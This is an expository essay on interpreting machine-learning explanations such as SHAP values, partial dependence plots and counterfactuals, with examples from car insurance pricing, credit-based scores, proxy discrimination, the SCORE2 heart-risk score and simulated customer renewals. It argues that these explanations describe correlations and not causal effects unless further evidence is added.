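The European Union's AI Act treats the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, but not car insurance. For insurers' other AI systems, the European insurance supervisor EIOPA asked in an August 2025 opinion for explanations suited to their audience and to the risk involved. Data protection law may entitle a customer to more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which the company could find out by rerunning its model. A driver could ask for the same if a fully automated premium affected them seriously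 enough.

### Correlation, a rational explanation or a cause

Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), which took effect in 2006, American actuaries can treat a characteristic as related to cost if differences in actual or reasonably expected experience correlate with it. It is "not necessary for the actuary to establish a cause and effect relationship".

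The commissioners at first seemed to want more. Kuo and Lupton quote the commissioners' draft guidance of October 2019, under which every input should have "an intuitive or demonstrable actual relationship to expected loss or expense". Because of the "or", an insurer could meet this standard with a demonstrated correlation that nobody found intuitive. The commissioners went further in other passages. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, a protest from a trade association of mutual insurers, quotes one in which they asked modellers to document their "basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. NAMIC objected that courts judge a rating factor by its predictive accuracy, and that commissioners could not bring in a causal test through a white paper.

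R Street Institute's *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020* (2020), a comment from a think tank, welcomed the softening of "logical and intuitive" to "rational" in one passage, because a valid variable may turn out to be counterintuitive. Under the best practices that the NAIC adopted later that year, regulators need only check whether inputs are related to differences in expected loss or expense. The white paper leaves the importance of causality, including its place under Standard 12, as a topic for later guidance.

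| Document | What the insurer or actuary should show | Proof of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 12, in force | Costs correlate with the characteristic | Not required |
| NAIC draft, 2019 | An intuitive or demonstrable relationship to loss | "Causal understanding" requested in places |
| NAIC best practices, 2020 | Inputs are related to differences in loss or expense | Left for later guidance |
| NAIC tree-model guidance, 2022 | A plot and a rational explanation for each variable | "Neither practical nor expected" |
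| Standard 12, proposed revision | A rational explanation that the relationship is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary | Not required |

The proposed revision, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, was open for comment until May 2024. The board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts*, a list that runs into 2026, still shows it as unadopted. The actuaries and the commissioners have therefore moved towards the same middle position, in which a correlation needs a sensible explanation but not proof.

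Requiring a sensible explanation for each variable can keep some odd ones out of a model. In the NAIC's example, an insurer that uses data on murders or thefts to predict wind damage would have to explain why. But people can usually explain an effect in either direction. If predicted cost falls with the age of a car, the insurer can point to cheap replacements, and if it rises, to worn brakes. Kuo and Lupton's curve fell in some places and rose in others, and its final rise was probably due to a shortage of old cars in the data.

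A causal explanation is more useful if it makes a prediction that the regulator can check. If older cars cost less to insure because thieves take less value when they steal one, then claim costs should fall steeply with the car's age for theft but only slightly for injuries to other people. An insurer that models each type of claim separately can show whether they do. This comparison could show that the explanation is wrong, though it would not establish a cause.

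Regulators sometimes reject a variable even though it correlates with cost. Materials from the NAIC (2024) call it inappropriate to rate households by how common dog ownership is in their area. The insurer should instead find out whether each household has a dog. The area figure might well predict claims, but an insurer using it would charge people without dogs for their neighbours' animals.

### Credit-based insurance scores

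A credit-based insurance score is a number calculated from items in someone's credit report, such as late payments, debts and recent applications for credit. It is designed to predict insurance claims, while an ordinary credit score is designed to predict missed loan payments. Most American states let car insurers use these scores, but California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not.

There is strong evidence that the scores predict claims. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of car policies from five large insurers. Customers with lower scores made more claims and cost more in total, even after adjustment for the other rating variables. The scores also predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group. One commissioner dissented, objecting that the agency had relied on data the insurers supplied voluntarily.

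Nobody has established why the scores work. One theory is that people who are careful with money are also careful on the road, and Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden argued in 2007 that traits such as impulsiveness could affect both. Another is that people without savings claim for small losses that others would pay for themselves, in which case the scores would predict claims without predicting accidents. A third is that the scores stand in for income. Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum tested this in 2017 with data on individual households' incomes and found that the scores did not. Their result doesn't rule out the second theory, because income is different from savings. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that it lacked the evidence to choose between the explanations.

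The attribution "low score: +$110" would look the same under every theory, so it can't show which one is right, but further data might. If the scores stand in for careless driving, they should lose weight once the model includes good records of speeding and braking, just as insulin lost its weight in the simulated kidney hospital when diabetes was added. If they reflect a need to claim for small losses, they should predict minor damage much better than serious injuries.

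Insurers argue that the reason doesn't matter. NAMIC makes the general argument that safer customers should pay less and that pricing by risk helps keep insurers solvent. Without the scores, people who cost less to insure would pay more to cover those who cost more. Critics reply that a divorce, a lost job or a hospital bill can ruin someone's credit without changing how they drive. *Consumer Reports* found in 2015 that a Florida driver with a clean record and poor credit could pay about $1,500 a year more than one with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. Better evidence on prediction would not resolve this disagreement, because the insurers are arguing about expected cost and the critics about what people should be held responsible for. In a 2021 letter, regulators noted that rating characteristics were being publicly challenged for a "perceived lack of a relationship to risk"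 (Insurance Journal, 2021).

The scores easily meet the current Standard 12. They also pass a test of rational explanation, since any of the theories would satisfy it. They would fail a requirement to prove causation, but so would the age of the car and probably most of the factors in a normal rating plan.

An insurer that cares only about prediction still has to watch what produces a correlation. During the pandemic, a federal relief law required lenders to report many borrowers with postponed payments as up to date. Washington State's insurance commissioner argued that this had made credit scores unreliable and tried to suspend insurers' use of them, but a court overturned the ban in 2022. Whatever the merits of the ban, a change in reporting rules can change people's credit scores without changing how they drive.

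Federal law entitles customers to a notice when their credit report raises their premium. Many states also require the insurer to give the main reasons, often up to four. "Too many recent applications for credit" is a fair explanation of the score and may help a customer improve it. A better score would lower the premium, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce the customer's accidents.

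### Finding faults and improving simpler models

Insurers can use explanations before a regulator sees the filing. Kuo and Lupton recommend partial dependence plots for checking candidate models, since analysts can investigate any unexpected curve. An importance ranking can expose target leakage. For example, a model might include the number of months each car was insured. A wrecked car usually leaves its policy early, so short periods would be associated with large claims. The feature would rank high, but the insurer doesn't know its value when quoting a price to a new customer.

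An insurer can also use a complex model to build a better simple one. Roel Henckaerts, Katrien Antonio and Marie-Pier Côté published a method for this in 2022. They first fit boosted trees to the claims and draw partial dependence curves for single features and pairs of features. They then group values with similar effects, so that drivers aged 35 to 50, say, might become one category. Finally, they fit a GLM using these categories and the most useful pairs. On six public sets of insurance data, the GLM's predictions came close to those of the boosted trees.

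For a filing, the GLM has an advantage over the tree model with plots attached, because a regulator who reads the GLM's table of factors sees how the insurer actually sets prices, not a summary that may misdescribe it. In return, the insurer gives up a little accuracy. The GLM's factors are still correlations, whichever model suggested them. To learn whether a discount would persuade customers to renew, the insurer needs causal evidence that neither model contains.

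### When the model has no column for the protected trait

The law forbids insurers from using certain traits, such as race, and most pricing models have no column for them. The attribution for race is then zero or missing, whether or not the model's prices differ by race. Other features may act as *proxies*, predicting cost partly because they correlate with the trait.

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 customers in two groups, A and B, and group membership is a legally protected characteristic. Customers in group A cost the insurer $200 more per person for reasons it doesn't record, such as more dangerous roads near home. Within each group, customers with low credit scores cost $100 more per person.

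| Invented data | Group A | Group B | Price without the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 800 people, $700 each | 200 people, $500 each | $660 |
| High score | 200 people, $600 each | 800 people, $400 each | $440 |

The model uses only the score, and it correctly predicts $660 for low scorers and $440 for high scorers. That gap is $220, but low and high scorers in the same group differ by only $100. The other $120 arises because low scorers mostly belong to group A. For a low scorer, the marginal Shapley value of the score is +$110, measured from the average of $550, and that of group membership is zero.

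For a low scorer in group A, conditional Shapley values, which share credit among correlated features, would assign $33 to group membership and $77 to the score. The $33 is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure the proxy effect. Even if the insurer cut the gap between the two prices to $100, the conditional value for group membership would be $15, because the groups would still differ in their scores.

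Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich proposed a remedy in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022). Write *Y* for a customer's cost, *X* for the permitted features and *D* for the protected trait. A model that ignores the trait charges

E[*Y* | *X*] = Σ E[*Y* | *X*, *D* = *d*] × P(*D* = *d* | *X*)

where the sum runs over the groups. The last factor is how the proxy gets in, because it lets the insurer infer someone's likely group from their other features. Lindholm and colleagues replace it with the same mix of groups for everybody:

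discrimination-free price = Σ E[*Y* | *X*, *D* = *d*] × P(*D* = *d*)

Half of the customers in the example belong to each group, so a low scorer pays ½ × $700 + ½ × $500 = $600, and a high scorer pays $500. The gap is now the $100 found within each group. This is the same averaging that produces a partial dependence plot, applied to a model that includes the trait. It would also give the causal effect of the score if group membership were the only confounder, which is unlikely for something as complicated as credit.

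To calculate these prices, an insurer needs to know the protected trait for at least some customers, and many insurers don't collect it or aren't allowed to. The method also leaves a difference between the groups, because more people in group A have low scores. Group A would pay $580 on average and group B $520, compared with $616 and $484 before. Someone who thinks the scores themselves reflect past discrimination will want to reduce the difference further. An insurer may object that group A costs $680 per person, and that a competitor could attract the high scorers by charging them $440 instead of $500. That risk is smaller if every insurer has to follow the same rule. In more complicated examples, the new prices may not add up to the total cost, and the insurer has to adjust them.

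The Federal Trade Commission made a similar comparison with real policies. Adding credit-based scores to a pricing model raised the average predicted cost by 10.0% for African Americans and by 4.2% for Hispanics. When the agency's model also controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. On these figures, the scores worked mostly by predicting claims within groups and only slightly as a proxy for those characteristics. That answers the accusation that the scores are mainly a proxy, but both groups still faced most of the original increase after the controls were added. The data are more than 20 years old and cover older scores and a handful of insurers.

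Such a test requires data on the protected trait and a model fitted with it, and ordinary explanation plots include neither. People can also make explanation plots misleading, so a regulator should not accept them as the only evidence that a model is fair. Some insurers check variables one at a time before filing. In United Policyholders' *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge*, an actuary named Andrews recalls that her former company's lawyers had to approve every variable in a model, and suspects that other companies skip this step. Lawyers can catch an obvious proxy for race this way, but they are less likely to catch one formed by a combination of features that each look harmless.

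## A heart-risk score explained to a doctor and a patient

A patient with a high heart risk gains nothing from a lower score alone, unlike a driver, who pays less when the premium falls. Carriero and colleagues describe a cardiologist using SCORE2, the European score for cardiovascular risk, with a patient who wants to know why the risk is high and what might improve it. They treat both as causal questions, but the first can also mean "why did the score come out high?", which a doctor can answer exactly.

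### A 50-year-old smoker in Lithuania

SCORE2 estimates the chance that someone without cardiovascular disease will have a heart attack or stroke, or die of cardiovascular disease, within ten years. Its developers fitted it to 677,684 people aged 40 to 69 in 13 European countries and tested it on another 1,133,181, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. For men, the equation they published in 2021 starts with

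risk = 1 − 0.9605^exp(*s*)

Here 0.9605 is the estimated proportion of men with reference values (aged 60, non-smoking, with set blood pressure and cholesterol readings) who go ten years without such an event. The sum *s* adds a weight for each way the patient differs from them. At age 50, smoking adds 0.75 to *s*, an extra 20 points of systolic blood pressure adds 0.33, and an extra 0.5 millimoles per litre of HDL ("good") cholesterol subtracts 0.36. A second step rescales the result to match how common the disease is in the patient's part of Europe.

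A man of 50 who smokes and has a systolic pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 and HDL of 1.3 has an *s* of 0.23, which gives a risk of 5.0% before rescaling. Lithuania is in the highest of four risk regions, so *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention*, a study of Lithuanian patients, rescales its estimates for that region. The same rescaling raises this man's estimate to 14.0%.

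His doctor can tell him which entries raised his score. A 50-year-old man with the same cholesterol who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 120 would get 6.0%. Shapley values attribute about 5.6 percentage points of the difference to smoking and 2.5 to blood pressure. These attributions depend on whom he is compared with. Compared with a 60-year-old who is otherwise identical, only his age would contribute, and it would lower his score.

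The same breakdown helps catch errors in the inputs. If someone had typed his HDL as 0.3 instead of 1.3, the estimate would be 23.9%, with HDL accounting for about ten points, and the doctor could check the laboratory report. The patient can also correct the record, for example if it still lists him as a smoker three years after he quit.

The doctor also needs to know what kind of people the score was developed from to judge whether it suits this patient. He is in the right age range and has no heart disease. If he had already had a heart attack, SCORE2 would be the wrong tool, but the program would still produce an equally clear list of contributions. The doctor can also see from the list of inputs what the estimate leaves out, such as a father who died of a heart attack at 45. *Bridging the evidence-to-practice gap in cardiometabolic prevention* therefore treats SCORE2 as one part of a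 wider clinical evaluation.

What the man should change is a different matter. The doctor can edit his record and recalculate:

| Change to the record | New estimate | Would the same change help the man? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker to non-smoker | 7.8% | Yes, although the benefit builds up over years |
| Systolic pressure from 140 to 120 | 10.9% | Yes, according to trials of blood pressure drugs |
| HDL from 1.3 to 1.8 | 10.7% | Probably not, according to trials of drugs that raise HDL |
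| Lithuania to Spain | 5.9% | Not by itself |

The equation supplies the middle column but not the last one. In the dal-OUTCOMES trial of 15,871 patients, published in 2012, the drug dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third without reducing heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. Yet raising HDL looks about as useful as lowering blood pressure in the equation, and for years many cardiologists expected it to be. Moving to Spain would not in itself change the state of the man's arteries.

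Even when a change helps, the new estimate doesn't show by how much. The 7.8% is the risk for men recorded as non-smokers, many of whom never smoked, while a man who quit yesterday has smoked for decades. To tell the patient how much a change would lower his risk, the doctor needs evidence from studies of quitting and treatment, or a model that predicts risk under a chosen treatment.

### Two experiments on what people infer

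Patients may draw causal conclusions from an explanation even if a doctor doesn't suggest them. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this on 364 people in Britain and Ireland. They used *counterfactual explanations*, which state how an input would have to differ for the model to give a different output. They chose salary as the topic because they expected people to already have ideas about it.

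In the first experiment, 93 participants imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read an explanation for each factor. For example, they read that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. The factors included plausible causes of higher pay (an advanced degree), things with no obvious connection to it (the plant, a smart watch) and likely results of it (expensive haircuts, a rented penthouse).

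For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The second rating measured causal belief, because someone can expect penthouse tenants to earn more without advising a friend to rent a penthouse to increase his income.

Participants who read explanations recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups did (*p* < 0.001 for both comparisons), but they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did (*p* = 0.36). The effect on recommendations was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Recommendations for the degree and for a change of employment sector did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because people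 already rated them highly.

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants and gave about half of them a warning. For those who read explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations, that a correlated factor may not cause higher pay, and that the explanations describe only these correlations. The warning appeared on its own page and again before the questions.

The warning weakened the recommendations of people who read explanations (*p* = 0.01), bringing them to about the level of people who saw only a prediction. Detailed comparisons by Tešić and Hahn show that these recommendations were still stronger than those of the control groups. In this experiment, just learning that an AI system used a factor had already made people more willing to recommend that factor, and the warning did not significantly reduce that effect.

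The study's conditions differed from those in a cardiologist's office. The AI system was imaginary, every explanation pointed towards higher pay, and nobody's health or income was at stake. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for subjects that people know less about, which might include cholesterol, but they did not test this. The study also repeated its warning before each set of questions, which made it much harder to overlook than a sentence near the end of a medical paper.

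Studies of clinicians have mostly measured trust or accuracy rather than causal beliefs. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, reports that explanations can raise, lower or leave unchanged clinicians' trust in a system. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heatmaps than with the AI system's output alone. With heatmaps, they also followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Jabbour's study, by contrast, found that explanations gave little protection against deliberately biased models. The evidence on causal beliefs is little more than stray remarks, such as one from a clinician in the heart disease study by Hossain and colleagues, who felt able to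 tell patients what to change.

### Explanation or validation as grounds for trust

Since about 2021, some doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued that clinicians should not rely on post-hoc explanations at all. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that such explanations are "fool's gold", because a second program produces a plausible account of the model's output without following the model's actual steps. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model completely, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

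Hatherley and colleagues reply that people often learn from simplified accounts, and cite a study in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would respond to a changed input. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares explanations to the ideal gas law, which is not exactly true of any real gas but still helps people understand how gases behave. The reply is persuasive for models that nobody can read, but SCORE2 doesn't need a simplified account. A doctor can explain the 14.0% exactly and still have no grounds for telling the man to raise his HDL.

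Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised another objection in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They argued that explanations can help developers examine a model as a whole, but do not help a doctor judge a single patient's result. A doctor looking at a heatmap has to guess what the network found in the highlighted area, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves.

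Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that this is mainly a problem with images. A pixel means nothing on its own, but a doctor knows what a glucose reading is and can consider whether it should matter for this patient. The doctor in Lithuania would notice the mistyped HDL in the same way. But familiar names also make it easier to misread an explanation as causal. According to *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), it is hard to avoid interpreting an explanation causally. Doctors may therefore trust a model because its explanation matches their beliefs, or reject a good one because it doesn't. For example, a kidney specialist might reject the Kidney Failure Risk Equation after seeing its negative age term.

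Critics also worry that explanations encourage people to rely too much on a model. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which explanations increased overreliance, and one in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. They respond that human experts' explanations are often biased and overconfident too, and medicine relies on them anyway. Cinà and colleagues propose better training, and note that nobody abandons significance tests because researchers misunderstand *p*-values. That comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because decades of statistics courses have not ended the misuse of *p*-values.

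The critics want validation instead. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. The critics argue that a model that has passed equally strict tests needs no explanation either. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* argues that trust should rest on validation, which compares a model's estimates with what happens to new patients, and on impact studies, which test whether using the model improves decisions. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation similarly names real-world evidence of better outcomes or decisions as the most convincing basis for trust.

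The comparison with drugs is a better argument for impact studies than for validation. A drug trial shows what the drug does to patients. Testing SCORE2 on 1.1 million people showed how well its estimates match actual events, so the doctor has good evidence for telling the man that his risk is about 14%. The test did not show that patients do better when their doctors use SCORE2, and it doesn't help the man decide what to change any more than an attribution does.

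Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can demand both explanation and validation rather than choose between them. They agree that explanations are generally not evidence of causal effects. But trials are slow and expensive, and they argue that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. In a 2022 preprint, they claimed that the "vast majority" of models are discarded at this stage for that reason. In the published version, they say only that models "may be discarded" in this way. Such screening saves money if it removes a model that relies on a hospital's scanner, but it could also remove a model with a surprising and correct association.

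The case for explanations is stronger when a doctor's judgment conflicts with a model's prediction. *Stop comparing spells* gives the example of an alert that a patient has a 73% chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. If the patient looks well, the doctor has to decide whether the alert reflects an early decline or a quirk in the records. An attribution might show that the alert depends on a temperature of 93°C, which must be a typing error. It might instead list a slightly fast pulse and a recent blood test, and the doctor still wouldn't know whether to trust the alert. In that case, validation gives the doctor a starting point, because it shows how often such alerts are right.

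### What consent requires

Some defenders of explanations appeal to the patient's right to decide. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* warns that informed consent is weakened when nobody can make sense of a model's output. Holm bases his main argument on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. He takes an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but he argues that in this one the doctor also needs to tell her why the system predicts better results from this operation than the alternatives.

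Most patients would surely want to know that. But the woman is asking about the effects of treatments, which an attribution does not measure. It might show that her age and the size of her tumour had raised the system's score for the operation, but not how much longer she might live if she chose it, or whether a smaller operation would do as well. Her doctor needs trials or other causal evidence comparing the treatments to answer those questions. Holm's example is therefore a better argument for that evidence than for a post-hoc explanation.

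Explanations are more useful to a patient who wants to contest a decision, and contesting it doesn't require knowing what causes the disease. If a clinic refuses a patient treatment because of a score, the patient can ask which entries counted against them, correct any errors, and object to a feature they consider unfair. Hatherley and colleagues would also give patients information about the institution behind the model, including how the model's designers tried to avoid bias and whether they worked with the people who use it.

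### Disclaimers and conclusions in clinical papers

Many clinical researchers now state that SHAP values are not evidence of causation, but some then write their conclusions as if they were. Abegaz and Frietze (2026), in *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, modelled how Americans responded to GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. They give the warning in two figure captions, the discussion and the limitations, where they write that readers should not interpret the predictors as "causal determinants of treatment response". A few paragraphs later, in the conclusion, they call body measurements "central determinants" of weight improvement, and describe diabetes duration, blood sugar and other treatments as "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

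The finding about weight shows why the wording matters. Abegaz and Frietze counted patients as improved if their BMI was below 30 about six months after they started the drug. A patient who starts at 31 and loses 4% of their weight ends just under 30 and counts as improved, while one who starts at 40 and loses 20% ends at 32 and does not. Starting BMI therefore predicts this outcome partly by arithmetic. The paper still suggests that people with less body fat may respond better to the drugs, even though it cites a meta-analysis of trials that found greater weight loss in heavier patients.

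Abegaz and Frietze did test for the problem. When they defined success as losing at least 5% of body weight, their best models' AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.72. When they kept the original definition and removed starting BMI from the features, it fell only to 0.90. They took the second result as a sign that arithmetic did not fully explain the models' performance. However, they describe removing only BMI, and starting weight would carry much of the same information. A doctor who read only the conclusion might withhold the drugs from heavier patients, who could have the most to gain.

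*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, the study of births after fertility treatment, keeps to its disclaimer much better. It recommends that clinics give priority to recording the eight features the model uses, but immediately adds that these may not be the main causes of a live birth. This caution is useful because the "embryo quality" feature also depends on the number of embryos. Level 3 means one high-quality embryo and has an average SHAP value of +0.24, while level 5 means two and has an average of +0.42. Anyone who interpreted those values as effects might routinely transfer two embryos, which makes twins and their complications more likely.

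Reviews also vary in how well they separate explanation from causation. *Artificial intelligence in cardio-oncology*, from 2026, says it is essential to establish causes, not just correlations, when studying heart damage from cancer treatment. It then recommends counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest changes to the inputs that would alter a prediction, and says they directly support a doctor who asks what would have to be different for a patient to avoid the damage. But those changes are only guaranteed to alter the prediction, and may not prevent the damage. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics*, also from 2026, correctly warns that an explanation doesn't prove that changing a highlighted variable would change the outcome, but the same sentence says that explanations let clinicians judge whether a model's output is "clinically actionable".

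These examples do not show how common the problem is. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of AI in surgery, asserts that many medical models learn associations and then imply effects of treatment, but it gives no count. The closest count covers observational health research in general. Noah Haber and colleagues assessed 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals for *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022). In about 45% of cases, the recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the sentence that linked exposure and outcome. There seems to be no similar count for papers that explain prediction models, but one would be fairly easy to make. Reviewers could sample papers that contain a disclaimer and check whether the recommendations would still make sense if none of the features were causes.

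### What reporting guidance and law ask for

The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024. A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge a study's quality and risk of bias. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) describes both as focused mainly on sound methods and complete reporting, not on how to interpret explanations. It proposes that developers also check that explanations make clinical sense, repeat them on up to 1,000 resamples of the data to see whether the ranking of features holds, and assess whether the leading features are plausible causes.

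Under the last check, a model fails if its explanations depend mostly on features without a plausible mechanism. Zhang and colleagues also state that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects and that causal claims need separate methods, so it is odd to reject a prediction model because its best predictors may not be causes. The check can also give false reassurance. HDL would have passed it easily because it helps carry cholesterol away from the arteries, and drug companies spent a great deal of money on raising HDL because they found that mechanism persuasive.

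In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gives developers a reason to make software explainable to doctors. It exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, though that basis need not be causal. SCORE2 meets this condition easily because a doctor can work through the equation by hand.

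The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation using the AI system must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The data protection right that might help an insurance customer applies to automated decisions, so it would not normally apply when a doctor weighs a score alongside other findings.

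The ordinary law of consent may give a patient his strongest claim to the information he most needs. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A British doctor who offers a 50-year-old smoker a cholesterol-lowering drug therefore has to discuss the drug's possible effects and the alternatives, neither of which appears in the breakdown of the patient's SCORE2 estimate.

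## What must be added before a causal claim

To tell a patient what a drug would do, a doctor needs either an experiment or records combined with assumptions about why some patients took the drug and others didn't. A company needs the same kind of evidence to know what would make its customers stay. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg and colleagues, simulates 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription.

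The simulated company records eight features of each customer, but not how much the customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer has run into. Dillon and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the records and computed SHAP values. Because they had written the simulation, they could also intervene on each feature, rerun the simulation, and see how renewals changed.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
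|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Stronger economy, more renewals | The same |
| Advertising aimed at the customer | More advertising, more renewals | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | A small increase |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |

The model's three most influential features were the discount, advertising and bug reports, so a manager who acted on the features in order of influence would have been wrong about the first three.

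The simulation draws the state of the economy at random for each customer, independently of everything else about them, so its effect can't be mistaken for another feature's, or the reverse. In the published code, moving from the weakest economy to the strongest roughly doubles the odds of renewal.

The company advertises most to customers who use the product heavily or have upgraded recently, and both groups tend to renew anyway. Boosted trees favour simple rules, so the model relies more on advertising, which summarises both causes in one column, than on usage and upgrades. Ma and Tourani similarly found that a symptom ranked above the exposures that caused it. The result looks plausible, so the company could have raised its advertising budget and discovered the mistake only when renewals did not increase.

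Sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. On the simulation's scale, a customer whose need for the product is −1 gets an average discount of 31%, while one whose need is +1 gets 19%. The larger discount multiplies the first customer's odds of renewal by about 1.04, but the lower need divides them by about 12. Need is not one of the model's inputs, so the model attributes the difference to the discount.

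Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, and report more of the ones they find. Each bug slightly lowers the odds of renewal, and reporting it has no effect on renewal. A finance department can still use bug reports to forecast revenue, as long as nobody uses the correlation to advise the engineers.

### When a partial dependence plot equals a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for a partial dependence plot has the same form as one that Pearl had derived for estimating causal effects from records. Write *X* for the feature of interest and *Z* for all the model's other features:

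partial dependence at *x* = Σ *f*(*x*, *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*)

E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)] = Σ E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*] × P(*Z* = *z*)

The sums run over the combinations of other features that occur in the population. The first formula averages the model's predictions, and the second averages true outcomes. They agree if the model's predictions match the true averages. Pearl's formula in turn gives the causal effect if *Z* meets his *back-door criterion*:

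- *Z* contains nothing that *X* affects, directly or indirectly.
- *Z* blocks every back-door path, meaning every route through the graph from *X* to *Y* that starts with an arrow pointing into *X*.

Including a confounder in *Z* blocks the path that runs through it, but including a collider opens a path that would otherwise be blocked.

The discount fails the second requirement because the company never recorded customers' need for the product, which affects both the discount and renewal. Sales calls fail the first because they lead to further contact with the customer and make the product seem more necessary, both of which encourage renewal. In the code, each call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal, but only 0.035 of that is direct. A model that also includes the further contact attributes much of the calls' effect to that contact. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a model to sales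 calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

When changing one feature would change others, *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes curves that include those further changes. Like causal Shapley values, these curves require a causal graph and still describe the model's output, which may change quite differently from patients' actual outcomes.

Advertising is a harder case because it meets both requirements, and the problem lies in the model's fit. Apart from chance, only usage and the date of the last upgrade determine advertising, and the company records both. Advertising affects none of the other features. But among customers with the same usage and upgrade date, advertising varies by only a few percent, so the records contain little information about what happens when advertising changes alone. The trees can attribute the effects of usage and upgrades to advertising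 and lose almost no accuracy. A high AUROC therefore doesn't establish that a model is good enough for Zhao and Hastie's purpose, which requires it to predict correctly what happens when the feature of interest varies and the others stay fixed.

Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution affects none of the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these features block every back-door path. Plots from three kinds of model suggest that buyers ignore pollution until it is fairly high, and that prices then drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal. They think such plots can suggest hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

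### Double machine learning

If the records include all the confounders, a better method than reading the prediction model is to estimate one effect at a time. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out a way of doing this with machine learning in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016). For advertising, it goes as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts each customer's advertising from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from what the company actually spent.
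2. Fit a second model that predicts renewal from the same confounders, and subtract its prediction from what the customer actually did.
3. Regress the leftovers from step 2 on the leftovers from step 1.

In its simplest form, the last step is

effect = Σ (leftover advertising × leftover renewal) / Σ (leftover advertising)²

Suppose the first model predicts advertising spending of 0.60 on a customer, and the company spends 0.62. The second model predicts a 70% chance that the customer renews, and the customer does. Subtracting the predictions from what happened leaves +0.02 for spending and, counting renewal as 1, +0.30 for renewal. One customer isn't enough to show an effect, but if advertising worked, customers who saw slightly more of it than their usage and upgrades predict should also renew slightly more often than predicted.

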